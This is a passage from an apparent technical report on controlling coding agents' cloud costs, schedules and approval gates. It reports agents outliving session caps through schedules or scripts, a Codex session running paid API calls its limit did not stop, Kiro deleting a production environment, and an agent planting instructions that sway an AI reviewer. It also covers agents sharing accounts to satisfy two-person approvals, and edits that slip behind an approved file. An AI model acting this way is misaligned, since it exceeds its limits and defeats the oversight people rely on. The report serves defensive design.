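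An agent could also create a schedule to keep itself running past its two-hour cap. Near the end of a session, it might save its notes in the repository and schedule a new session to continue from them. An agent told to finish a long task could do this without any wish to survive, because the cap would otherwise stop it from finishing. Whatever the reason, the work continues for as many sessions as the schedule starts.

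The best available evidence on this last behaviour comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that wakes an agent every 30 minutes and lets it create cron jobs. An agent could have written itself a to-do list and worked through it at each wake-up, but without explicit instructions the agents did this very rarely or not at all. They usually asked a person what to do next, even when told to act autonomously.

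That result is only mildly reassuring. Bugs often stopped scheduled tasks from starting. The researchers concede this may partly explain the lack of autonomy, although they did not see the behaviour after fixing their setup either. The study involved six named agents on two models from early 2026 and did not impose a session cap that would have made a schedule useful.

A July 2026 case is closer to the cost problem, although it involved no schedule. The forum user dev112 reports in *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) that a session of OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote scripts that called paid AI services directly, using keys from a file in its working folder. The scripts made 1,917 requests to OpenAI in one day and cost about $453. The user had expected the subscription limit to end the work, but it didn't apply to the scripts, and their calls didn't appear in the agent's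 request log.

The user says the agent wrote the scripts after reaching the limit. However, the post's line numbers put some of the script code near the start of the transcript and the limit message at the end, so the order is uncertain. The billing figures support the narrower point that a limit on the agent's session did not limit the programs the agent had started.

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an agent accidentally leaving a costly scheduled job behind, or creating one on its own initiative to keep itself running. This is only weak evidence that such cases don't happen, because nobody publishes counts of the scheduled jobs agents create, and a company that finds one on its bill has little reason to announce it.

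### Reviewing, expiring and paying for schedules

The easiest control is to **review every added or changed schedule** before its first run. On GitHub, this can be part of the review before a merge. The reviewer should multiply the cost of a run by the number of runs until the end date, because the total isn't visible in either the cron line or the cost of one run. Changes to scripts that an existing schedule calls need the same calculation.

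Merge review doesn't cover schedules that exist outside the repository. In Kubernetes, an administrator can let the agent create Jobs but not CronJobs. A Job that waits and repeats its work can still run like a scheduled task, so Jobs also need a time limit. GitLab's Developer role includes permission to create schedules, but a team can prevent the agent from doing so by withholding API access and letting it only push code.

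**A named owner** should be a person who receives the schedule's notifications and can say whether it is still useful. The actor GitHub assigns to a scheduled workflow isn't a reliable substitute, because changing the default branch can replace it. The team needs to record the owner separately, for instance in the workflow file or a label on the CronJob, and check for that person's schedules when they leave.

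**An end date** limits the damage when review and ownership fail. If every schedule an agent creates expires after seven days unless its owner renews it, the load test costs at most $2,688. In Airflow and GitHub Agentic Workflows, the team can require the existing end-date setting. For CronJobs, GitHub Actions and GitLab, the team needs a separate program to disable expired schedules. A date check inside the scheduled script is easier to add, but an agent that can edit the script can remove it.

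Expiry is risky for schedules that must keep running. If a backup job stops after seven days because its owner was on holiday, that could do more harm than a forgotten load test that keeps running. Teams can give such schedules a longer expiry period after a person has reviewed them and keep the short default for everything else.

**An inventory of active schedules** has to cover workflow files on default branches, GitLab projects, CronJobs in every namespace, Airflow and the agent products. GitLab gives administrators of self-managed installations a database query that lists active schedules with their owners' email addresses, though the query is meant to help them spread out load. One user asked in a GitLab feature request for a single table of all scheduled pipelines and their owners. Claude Code's cloud tasks are harder to find because they belong to individual accounts and aren't shared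 with teammates.

A list of schedules is more useful if it shows when each schedule last ran, how much that run cost, and which task led to the schedule. A reader would then notice that the load test runs 24 times a day for a checkout problem that somebody closed weeks ago.

**Charging scheduled runs to the original task** most directly addresses the gap in the session cap. The schedule carries the task's identifier, and a program outside the agent's control allows each run only if the task's remaining budget covers the run's maximum cost. If the task has $20 left and each run uses its $16 maximum, the program allows the first run and blocks the second.

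The team can still approve the full 30 days, but for $11,520 instead of $16. The check must reserve each run's maximum cost before the run starts, because the final cost is known only afterwards. It must also count overlapping runs together, or two runs could each reserve the same $16.

None of the products described here documents a budget that covers both a task and the schedules it creates. GitHub's daily credit limit comes closest because it adds up several runs, but it renews continuously, applies to each workflow separately and doesn't count machine use. A team can approximate such a budget by giving each agent task its own project or account with a fixed allowance and running the task's schedules only there.

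## How often agents change pipeline and infrastructure files, and how often people review them

On GitHub, a schedule takes effect only after somebody merges it, and many teams apply Terraform changes only after a merge. A reviewer could therefore stop a costly change before the merge, when it hasn't yet created anything. Data from public repositories roughly show how often agents propose such changes and how often anyone else reviews them. The data are less reliable for companies' private repositories, where the review rules and cloud accounts may be quite different.

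### How often agents change these files

In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 711,923 file changes in 8,031 pull requests written by five agents across 1,605 GitHub repositories. Each pull request changed at least one file in YAML, a text format that GitHub Actions and many other tools use for configuration. YAML files account for 3.25% of the file changes. The paper's abstract describes these as CI/CD configuration files, but according to the body, only 7,817 changes, or about 1.1% of the total, concern CI/CD. Of those, 96.77% are for GitHub Actions.

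Counting files understates how often agents touch pipelines, because a single edited workflow file can change everything a pipeline does. The share is higher when counted by pull request. In Ghaleb's comparison of merge rates, 2,383 of 33,580 pull requests (7.1%) changed CI/CD configuration.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, counted infrastructure more broadly, including workflow files, container settings, automation scripts and infrastructure-as-code. They studied 26,999 merged pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars. The AIDev dataset supplied 21,855 pull requests by six agents, and MOSAIC-3M supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people. In both datasets, about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed application code and infrastructure files together, compared with 3.3% of people's. Another 4.4% to 5.3% of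 the agents' pull requests changed infrastructure files but no application code.

Most of the mixed pull requests (72% to 77%) changed CI/CD files, and only 7% to 10% changed infrastructure-as-code. But these pull requests date from June and July 2025, and agents have written far more Terraform since then. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed files for Terraform or similar tools. Agents contributed fewer than 100 of these a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total.

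In most of these cases, the pull request came from a developer's or a bot's account, and only traces in the commits, such as a co-author line, showed that an agent was involved. A team that applies stricter rules to its agents' accounts would miss much of what agents write. The true number of such cases is probably higher, since some agents leave no trace.

Barrak and colleagues also found that agents' pull requests were much longer than people's. The median agent pull request was 302 lines when a developer or bot account opened it and 247 when the agent opened it under its own name, compared with 71 for people. In the earlier example, the edit that raises the number of machines from two to 200 is one line, which is easier to overlook among 300 changed lines than among 71.

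### How often the changes are merged and run successfully

In Ghaleb's data, maintainers merged 67.77% of the agents' pull requests that changed CI/CD configuration and 71.80% of those that didn't. The gap varied widely by agent. Maintainers merged OpenAI Codex's pull requests less often when they included CI/CD changes (77.01% against 82.89%), but merged GitHub Copilot's much more often (58.67% against 40.92%). The overall gap may therefore depend more on which agents change pipelines than on how maintainers judge those changes.

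Ghaleb also compared 99,930 GitHub Actions runs. They succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed GitHub Actions files and 74.87% when it did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Agents' workflow edits don't seem to break pipelines unusually often. But a run counts as successful if its jobs finish without an error, even if a test starts 200 machines instead of ten.

### How often somebody else reviews them

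Soualhi and Suleiman wanted to know whether adding infrastructure files to a pull request changes how people handle it. A direct comparison would mislead, because mixed pull requests tend to be larger, and larger ones may take longer whatever they contain. They therefore paired each mixed pull request with one that changed only application code, as follows:

1. Both pull requests had to come from the same agent, concern the same kind of component (such as a backend or a library), and belong to repositories in the same group of programming languages. Either both changed tests or neither did.
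2. Among the candidates that met these conditions, the researchers chose the one with the closest number of application files. They measured closeness on a logarithmic scale and allowed a difference of at most 0.28 standard deviations.
3. They used each pull request in only one pair, and dropped mixed pull requests without a close enough match.

For example, a Copilot pull request that changes four Python backend files and a workflow file could be paired with one that changes only four Python backend files. The matching produced 687 pairs from AIDev and 80 from MOSAIC-3M. About a third of the mixed pull requests had no match, mostly because they were too large. The same method produced 79 pairs of pull requests written by people.

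They then counted merges without outside review, in which nobody but the author had left a comment or a review. They ignored comments from bots.

| Pull requests | Merged without outside review: application code only | Merged without outside review: mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

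Between 43.1% and 56.2% of the agents' mixed pull requests had no outside review, compared with 19.0% of people's. The median time from opening to merging these unreviewed requests was under 31 minutes in both datasets. It is unclear whether infrastructure files make review more or less likely. In AIDev, agents' mixed pull requests received more outside review than their counterparts. In MOSAIC-3M they received less, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

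A merge can count as unreviewed here even if a developer read every line of the agent's work, as long as they left no comment. If the developer's own account opened the pull request, the researchers would have excluded any comments the developer did leave.

To check whether the gap merely reflects maintainers merging their own agents' work, Soualhi and Suleiman looked separately at 2,232 pull requests by outside contributors, who had no formal role in the project. People's pull requests received an outside review 82.7% of the time and agents' 63.6%. After adjustment for size, tests and the repository's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not a drop of 63.7 percentage points.)

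This result covers all kinds of pull requests, not only those with infrastructure files. It may also count some agents as outsiders even though a project maintainer assigned their task, because some agents open pull requests from their own accounts, which may have no formal role in the project.

Agents' mixed pull requests that received outside review **took a median of 49.8 hours to merge** in AIDev and 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M. Across all AIDev pairs, reviewed or not, the median was 16.60 hours for mixed requests and 3.47 hours for the others. The paper's abstract reports this 13.13-hour gap as a delay for reviewed requests, but the results section derives it from all the pairs. The median difference within pairs was only 0.84 hours, so the gap comes largely from a minority of very slow merges. MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay.

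The paper describes its findings as causal, which is stronger than its design allows. The pairs don't have to come from the same repository, and projects differ greatly in how they handle pull requests. Such differences can reverse a comparison. Barrak and colleagues found that infrastructure pull requests with undisclosed agent work had a higher merge rate than people's overall (87.4% against 78.9%), but a rate 4 percentage points lower within the same repositories.

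The data include only merged pull requests, so they omit dangerous changes that reviewers stopped. They also cover only two months of 2025, and AIDev lacks 94.5% of the Claude Code records for those months because GitHub's interface did not return the file lists.

Review habits seem to have changed since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed public repositories over a longer period. The share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. These figures cover all types of pull requests, so the trend for infrastructure changes may differ.

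Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had invoked the agent. If that developer counts as a reviewer, agents' work receives independent review more often than people's, and if not, less often. This kind of review is still useful for cloud costs. The developer who asked the agent to clear a backlog of orders is well placed to notice that 200 machines is too many, if they read the line that sets the number.

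Reviewers may also be agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but 57.63% of those were reviewed only by agents. That leaves about 30% of all the agents' pull requests with a recorded review by a person. Some of that was not really review, because about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

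This 30% is hard to reconcile with the roughly 86% that Agarwal and colleagues' figures imply for early 2026. Differences in repositories, dates and the definition of review could all contribute. A team that wants to know its own rate should therefore measure it, counting only reviews by a person who could have rejected the change.

### Whether agents write valid and secure Terraform

A lack of review matters less if agents rarely make mistakes. Three sets of tests from 2026 measured how often models write Terraform that works and that passes security checks.

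In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) asked models to write Terraform files for 186 descriptions of AWS infrastructure. Each answer had to pass `terraform validate`, which checks that the files are well formed, then `terraform plan`, and then a policy check that compared the plan with the task's requirements. GPT-5.4 passed all three on its first attempt in 62.4% of tasks. Of its 70 failures, 28 came at the policy check, so Terraform could have applied those files even though they didn't meet the requirements.

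The older GPT-4o passed 41.4% of tasks unaided, 70.4% when it could look up documentation, and 84.4% when it could also retry up to three times after seeing the error messages. Of the 14 policy failures that remained, 11 disappeared when Jouini showed the model the policy. They mostly concerned names that weren't in the task description. If a policy check blocks agents' changes, the agents should therefore be able to read the policy.

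Retrying also carries a risk that was outside the benchmark's scope. If the agent gets its error messages from the team's Terraform runner, every retry runs another plan with the runner's credentials.

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write Terraform for 17 AWS scenarios involving storage, encryption keys and networks, with 510 attempts per model. They ran two security scanners, Trivy and Checkov, on the valid files. An answer passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium or higher severity, and passed Checkov if it violated none of Checkov's AWS rules. The table gives the results for the three commercial models. The scanner results are for prompts that listed the security rules in detail.

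| Model | Valid | Valid, with a working plan | Passed Trivy | Passed Checkov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 71.2% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 59.4% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 62.4% | 16.4% | 1.4% |

When the prompt did not mention security, none of the three models' answers passed Checkov, and at most five per model passed Trivy. But Checkov is strict. The most common failed checks included those for event notifications and copies in a second region, which many teams don't want and which would cost more.

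Such numbers need a human comparison to show whether agents do worse than the engineers they assist. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) ran three scanners on 1,196 files from 12 model configurations and on 634 templates written by people. Among files with similar numbers of resources, the models' files had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human-written templates.

The models are not fully to blame for this gap, because 52 of the 100 task descriptions asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port. Without those tasks, every model is still above the human level, by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 4.2. The human templates came from only three public collections of production-style and reference infrastructure, which may be tidier than what most companies run.

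These tests also differ from an agent's usual work, which is to change an existing configuration rather than write a new one from a short description. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 such edits, using AWS's Cloud Development Kit instead of Terraform. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, completed 34%. Newer models have replaced the ones in all of these tests, so current agents probably fail less often.

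### A policy check tested in ten runs

An automatic policy check can stop a change even if no person reviews it. Goel tested this on a very small scale by repeating the four GPT-5.1 scenarios, again ten times each, with one safeguard designed for each. That brought the total to 80 runs.

In the pipeline scenario, scripts leaked secrets in every unprotected run, but none of the ten runs with a policy check was unsafe. The agent still completed its task every time, and the runs were shorter because it made fewer exploratory tool calls. Filtering out planted instructions reduced unsafe runs only from 90% to 50%.

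A change from ten out of ten to zero out of ten is very unlikely to be chance, so the experiment shows that a policy check can prevent this particular failure. It is much weaker evidence of how reliable the check is, because a check that missed a quarter of unsafe runs would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. Goel also designed the check for a known problem and didn't test it against an agent that tried other routes.

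### The machines that nobody counted

Barrak and colleagues come closest to measuring waste. They paired 2,645 pull requests by agents with ones by people from the same repositories, then looked for patterns in Terraform files that can waste resources. Agents introduced at least one such pattern in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people in 10.3%. Most cases concerned how teams store Terraform's state file. Only two of the agents' pull requests and four of the people's introduced oversized machines or databases.

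That is mildly reassuring about agents' choice of machine types, but we can infer little from it about the number of machines. The researchers counted a pattern only when it newly appeared, and one of their patterns is a fixed group of several machines without autoscaling. The block with `count = 2` in the earlier example already fits that pattern, so raising the count to 200 would probably not be counted.

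None of these studies measures the resources that agents' changes caused a deputy to create. Ghaleb has data on whether a pipeline run succeeded but not on what it started. Soualhi and Suleiman end their analysis at the merge, although a pipeline may create machines before a merge and a runner may apply the change long afterwards. Jouini and Vargas and colleagues ran `terraform plan` but don't report what the planned resources would have cost. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does deploy agents' work, in 136 tasks with containers and Kubernetes. It checks whether the services start and behave correctly, but not what they cost to run.

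Barrak and colleagues leave linking infrastructure changes to deployed resources and operating costs for future work. Public repositories don't contain the data needed, because the records of what a runner created and what it cost are in private cloud accounts. A company could make the link for its own agents by tagging every resource its runners create with the commit and the agent's task, then adding up the bill for each task. Until somebody publishes such figures, nobody can say how often an agent's pull request leads to an unexpected bill, or how large that bill usually is.

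## Merge reviews and deployment approvals

An approval gate stops work until a designated person or program allows it to continue. It can only stop what hasn't happened yet, so its value depends on where it comes between a commit and the resources the commit leads to. On GitHub, a team can put a gate in any of three places.

| Gate | What it withholds until approval | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
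| Before a workflow runs | Runner time, the job's repository token, and any secrets or cloud role the job could get | The agent's session and its push |
| Before a merge | The default branch, and with it new schedules, automatic applies and roles restricted to main | Tests and Terraform plans on the branch, with whatever credentials those jobs had |
| Before a job enters a protected environment | The job itself, the environment's secrets, and any role whose trust condition names the environment | Usually the merge, and any earlier jobs in the same run |

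### Before a workflow runs

In the earlier example, every push starts tests on ten machines, and only the first gate comes early enough to prevent that. For Copilot's pull requests, GitHub provides this gate by default as a button labelled "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells users to inspect the changes before clicking it, especially any changes in the workflows folder. Copilot's own session has used some runner time by then, because the agent works in a sandbox on GitHub Actions, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

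GitHub holds these runs back because it treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. It doesn't treat an agent that pushes with a developer's access token this way, so the gate depends on which account pushes the code, not on whether an AI wrote it.

Since March 13, 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off the gate for Copilot. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The risk depends on what the jobs can do. In the example, Copilot could start ten machines with every push if the gate were off.

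### Before a merge

The merge gate exists only where an administrator has set it up. Without a rule that requires approvals, a reviewer who selects "Request changes" is only giving an opinion, and the author can merge anyway. With such a rule, GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes these effects:

- Authors cannot approve their own pull requests.
- If a collaborator with write access requests changes, nobody can merge until the same collaborator approves.
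- If the administrator has also turned on the dismissal of stale approvals, a new commit that changes code cancels the approval.
- Repository owners and administrators can still merge without an approval.

A general rule like this doesn't ensure that the approver knows anything about cloud costs. Two settings tie reviewers to particular files. A CODEOWNERS file lists the people or teams responsible for particular paths, and GitHub requests their reviews. The newer required reviewer rule is meant for enforcement. An administrator picks a team, a set of file patterns and a number of approvals, and can apply the rule across many repositories. GitHub's (2025) example requires two approvals from one team for changes to workflow and YAML files. According to GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), the rule supplements CODEOWNERS, which remains the better tool for naming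 individuals and requesting optional reviews.

Path rules can miss important changes if their file patterns are too narrow. A rule for workflow files would miss the script in which the agent raised the number of test machines from 10 to 200. A rule for `.tf` files, which hold Terraform's resource blocks, would miss `worker_count = 200` in a variables file, which usually ends in `.tfvars`. Path rules suit Terraform better than tests, because infrastructure files tend to be in predictable places, while almost any file in the repository can affect what a test pipeline does.

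The merge gate also comes too late for tests and plans on the branch and, with the default settings, for an Atlantis apply.

### Before a job enters a protected environment

If a job names an environment such as Production, GitHub can hold the job until a reviewer approves it. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an administrator can list up to six users or teams as reviewers, who need only read access to the repository. One approval is enough, so adding reviewers makes approval easier to get. Once a reviewer approves the job, it starts and can use the environment's secrets, but if a reviewer rejects it, the workflow fails.

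An administrator can add other conditions to the environment:

- A wait timer delays the job by up to 30 days. It gives people time to object, but if nobody looks, the job goes ahead.
- A branch restriction admits only certain branches. The option "Protected branches only" has a trap, because it admits every branch if the repository has no branch protection rules at all.
- Custom rules, which are in public preview, let an outside system such as Datadog or ServiceNow give or refuse the approval.

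Administrators can bypass these protections by default. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a "Start all waiting jobs" button that lets them force waiting jobs through after entering a comment. A team whose agents work under an administrator's account has good reason to disable the bypass in the environment's settings.

Many companies can't require approval before a deployment, because GitHub offers required reviewers and wait timers for private repositories only with GitHub Enterprise. A company on the cheaper Team plan gets environments, environment secrets and branch restrictions, but has to rely on merge reviews for a person's approval.

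The gate covers only jobs that name the environment, so it doesn't protect a cloud key that the team has also stored as a repository secret.

### When the agent and its user share an account

GitHub Actions has a self-review setting that, when turned on, prevents whoever started a deployment from approving it. Before GitHub added the setting, a required reviewer could start a deployment and then approve it, according to GitHub's announcement. GitHub's documentation says the setting ensures that more than one person always reviews a deployment to a protected environment.

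That was a reasonable claim when each account belonged to one person. The rule compares accounts, and an agent breaks the link between accounts and people. Suppose Alice and Bob are developers on the shop's team, and both use agents:

| Who opens the pull request | Whose account approves it | Does the approval count? | Who has checked the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, at Alice's request | Alice's | No | Only the person who asked for it |
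| Another agent with its own account, at Alice's request | Alice's | Yes | Only the person who asked for it |
| An agent using Alice's account | Alice's | No | At most Alice |
| An agent using Alice's account | Bob's, used by Bob's agent | Yes | Possibly nobody |

GitHub records who assigned a task to Copilot and doesn't count that person's approval. It has no such record for an agent that a developer runs on a laptop or in another company's cloud. If that agent has its own account, the developer can direct the work and also give the only approval. If it uses the developer's account, GitHub correctly refuses the developer's approval, but the agent may be able to approve other people's pull requests in the developer's name. Two such agents, using different developers' accounts, can then satisfy a rule that the team wrote to require two people.

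Deployments have the same weakness. If the setting that prevents self-review is off and Alice is a listed reviewer, an agent using one of Alice's tokens with sufficient permissions could start a deployment and approve it. If the setting is on but the agent started the deployment from its own account, Alice can approve it alone. In either case the log shows an approval by Alice, just as it would after a careful review.

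Giving each agent its own account makes the log more accurate but doesn't identify the person who requested a change. For infrastructure files, the team can use the required reviewer rule with a GitHub team made up only of people, and keep those people's tokens away from agents. It also needs its own rule that people don't approve changes they asked for, because GitHub can't enforce that for most agents.

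### When the approver is an AI

Copilot's reviews never counted toward the required number of approvals until September 1, 2026, when GitHub began a public preview in which they can. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* says that the option is off by default and that administrators control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository. Repository administrators can also restrict it to certain file paths, such as documentation. Copilot's approval lapses if somebody pushes new commits.

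A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The September announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote. In a repository that requires one approval and has both features turned on, a change could therefore reach main without a person reviewing it.

The agent that wrote the change can also influence the review. GitHub notes that Copilot reads a repository's review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test changes to them. Suppose the agent that raises the machine count to 200 also adds a line to the instructions saying that the team uses large groups of machines to clear backlogs. Copilot then uses that line as guidance when it reviews the increase, though the agent may only have meant to document its decision. Repository administrators can turn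 off custom instructions for reviews. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) reports that this setting became available through the API in November. That update did not change the rule on approvals.

Anthropic released a similar feature in November 2026. With Claude Approvals, a team writes a policy file that says how many people must approve changes to each path and where Claude may approve instead. The service reads the policy from the default branch, so an agent can't loosen it from within the pull request being checked. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* acknowledges that a change can still merge without human review. The author can satisfy a policy that requires one person, and a policy that requires none can let a bot's pull request merge without anyone seeing it. Claude can also approve a change that hasn't been reviewed at all, because giving it permission to approve doesn't start a review.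 Anthropic recommends that most customers first run the feature in a mode that only reports what it would have decided.

There is some evidence on how much these reviewers catch. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's estimates for three tiers of Copilot review:

| Tier | Issues caught | Median cost per review | Median time |
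|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Even the most expensive tier missed about a third of the issues. The figures for Lite and Balanced come from 1.4 million pull requests, while those for Max come from 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, so the tiers weren't tested on the same work. The estimates cover issues in general and don't show how often Copilot notices an expensive number. People miss issues too, and the table has no human figure for the same pull requests, so it doesn't show whether Copilot is a worse approver than a busy colleague.

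Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports Anthropic's data on its own Claude Code team, where the number of merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. This suggests that faster merging did not come with more visible breakage. But Claude's review was one part of a broader process, and better coding models could have produced the same trend. A change that works but costs too much may also never be reverted.

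### The AWS outage linked to Kiro

The best-known dispute over a missing approval concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times linked it to an outage at AWS. GeekWire reports that four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds, from the same reporting, that the AI's output did not get the approval that human workers' changes usually would.

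Amazon answered that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said a role had the wrong permissions, which could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. Amazon also disputed the scale, saying that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon called the Financial Times' claim of a second incident entirely false. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that this incident took place elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS.

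The two accounts of the December outage differ less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the changes. In the same incident, an agent can choose a destructive action, a role can permit it, and a team can have no rule requiring someone else to agree. Amazon's remedy fits that reading, because its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access. As described, a second person reviews the access, but not necessarily each change made with it. Amazon has given no figures on how well this works.

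Neither account mentions a pipeline. If Kiro used the misconfigured role directly, Kiro itself was the deputy, and none of GitHub's three gates would have applied. A gate on commits protects production only if the agent can't change production without a commit.

A second dispute followed in March, when *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon had added new human checks after four serious incidents on its retail website in one week. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but the reference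 was removed before the meeting for which the document was written. The peer review that followed the December outage is thus the only new approval that Amazon has confirmed.

### What the gates are worth

The main argument for a gate is that a second person may know something the agent doesn't, such as that the shop has never needed more than ten machines. A gate also records who approved which commit, which helps when somebody has to trace an unexpected bill. Finally, it adds a pause when waiting does little harm, since delaying the 200 machines by an hour is better than spending $800 to run them for an hour by mistake.

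**Delay** is the most obvious drawback, and it was GitHub's reason for the March setting. If the agent in the example pushed eight times and had to wait for a click after each push, a person would have to respond up to eight times, and the two-hour session could run out while the agent waited. Waiting for a merge can take far longer, with a median of 49.8 hours for some reviewed agent pull requests.

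**Approval fatigue** means people who receive many requests stop examining them. Suppose a reviewer gets 40 requests per working day, or 800 in a month, and one of them is a serious mistake. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right on 799 out of 800 and gets almost no feedback that anything is wrong. Agents make this worse by increasing the number of requests without adding reviewers.

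There is little measured evidence of reviewer fatigue. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* mentions that half of developers say they don't check AI-generated code because doing so takes longer than reviewing a colleague's. That is consistent with fatigue, but the article doesn't name the survey, and people may skip a slow task even if repetition hasn't tired them. A proper test would have the same reviewers judge a long series of changes with known mistakes and compare how many they catch early and late.

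Vendors already treat approval fatigue as a problem. Since October 26, 2026, Copilot has offered a mode in which a model approves the agent's requests to run commands, access files or open web addresses if it classifies them as clearly safe, and a person reviews the rest. In *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, Thomas places this mode between confirming every action and accepting everything. It probably helps with routine requests, but a model that judges only the command could easily classify a push as safe, because the 200 machines appear only after a pipeline or a Terraform runner has acted on it.

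Human reviewers, too, often can't see the effect of what they approve. The merge reviewer may see only the line `worker_count = 200`. The environment reviewer sees a waiting job, the environment's name and a comment field. Neither screen shows the number of new machines or their hourly cost, which a Terraform plan and a cost estimate can provide.

A team can ease the first two problems by asking for fewer approvals. If jobs on agents' branches have no secrets and no cloud role, they can run without approval. Reviewers then have more time for infrastructure changes and production deployments, where their approval determines whether machines start. The team can also check whether reviewers are still reading the changes by occasionally submitting one with an absurd machine count to a repository whose runner can't apply it.

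## Whether an approval covers everything that runs

An approval gate can check only what the approval recorded, which is often a single file or command. The run usually reads other files. If somebody edits one of them after the approval, the run can do something different and still pass the check.

### An edit behind the approved file

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, showed that an approval tied to a workflow file can miss a change to the infrastructure code the workflow applies. Hossen tested this, without deploying anything, on a copy of a public repository whose deployment workflow applies a Terraform configuration. The approval recorded the workflow file's path and its digest, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Hossen then edited a Terraform module that defines cloud roles, letting a role that could already read a storage bucket write to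 it too. The check accepted the run because the workflow file was unchanged.

In a second repository, the approved file was a policy check that decides whether a change may go ahead, and its thresholds were in a separate settings file. Hossen edited one line of the settings file to lower the number of approvers required for a high-risk change from one to zero, again without changing the approved file.

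The shop's pipeline would have the same weakness if its approvals covered only `deploy.yml`. An agent could change `worker_count` from 2 to 200 in the variables file after the approval, and the digest of `deploy.yml` would still match. Hossen calls this the approval-record form of indirect poisoned pipeline execution. It doesn't require an attacker, because an agent may keep working on the files while it waits for an answer.

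Minutes or months can pass between approval and run. On GitHub, when a job names a protected environment, the reviewer approves the job, not a list of files. If the job then fetches a branch by name, it gets whatever the branch contains at that moment, including any commits the agent pushed while the reviewer was reading.

Approvals inside agent products can have the same gap. GCVE's *GHSA-XF99-J42Q-5W5P* (2026) warns that if a harmless local script changed after a user approved it, OpenClaw might run the changed code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32979* (2026) lists version 2026.3.11 as the fix. According to Hossen, OpenClaw now refuses such commands unless the approval is tied to exactly one local script. This protects the script but not the other files it reads.

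A standing approval lasts longest. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a Claude Code user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a command, Claude Code saves a rule for future sessions in the same repository. The rule matches the text of the command. OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar Codex feature that matches the beginning of a command. A rule that allows `make deploy` therefore still applies after somebody rewrites the Makefile.

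The code editor Cursor had a related flaw in how it handled approvals of MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) describes how someone with write access to a shared repository could replace an approved server's command with a malicious one without Cursor asking the user to approve the change. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3.

### The authority set and four ways to bind it

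Hossen uses the term "authority set" for all the repository files that a run is configured to read. Unlike effective authority, the set is only a list of files. It contains the approved file and everything that file references, directly or indirectly, such as scripts and modules. In the storage bucket case, the set has 44 files: the workflow, a file that defines the deployment task, and 42 Terraform files.

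An approval binds a file if it records enough to detect a later change to it. Let F be the authority set and B the set of files that an approval binds:

- The binding is sound if F ⊆ B, so that no file the run reads can change unnoticed.
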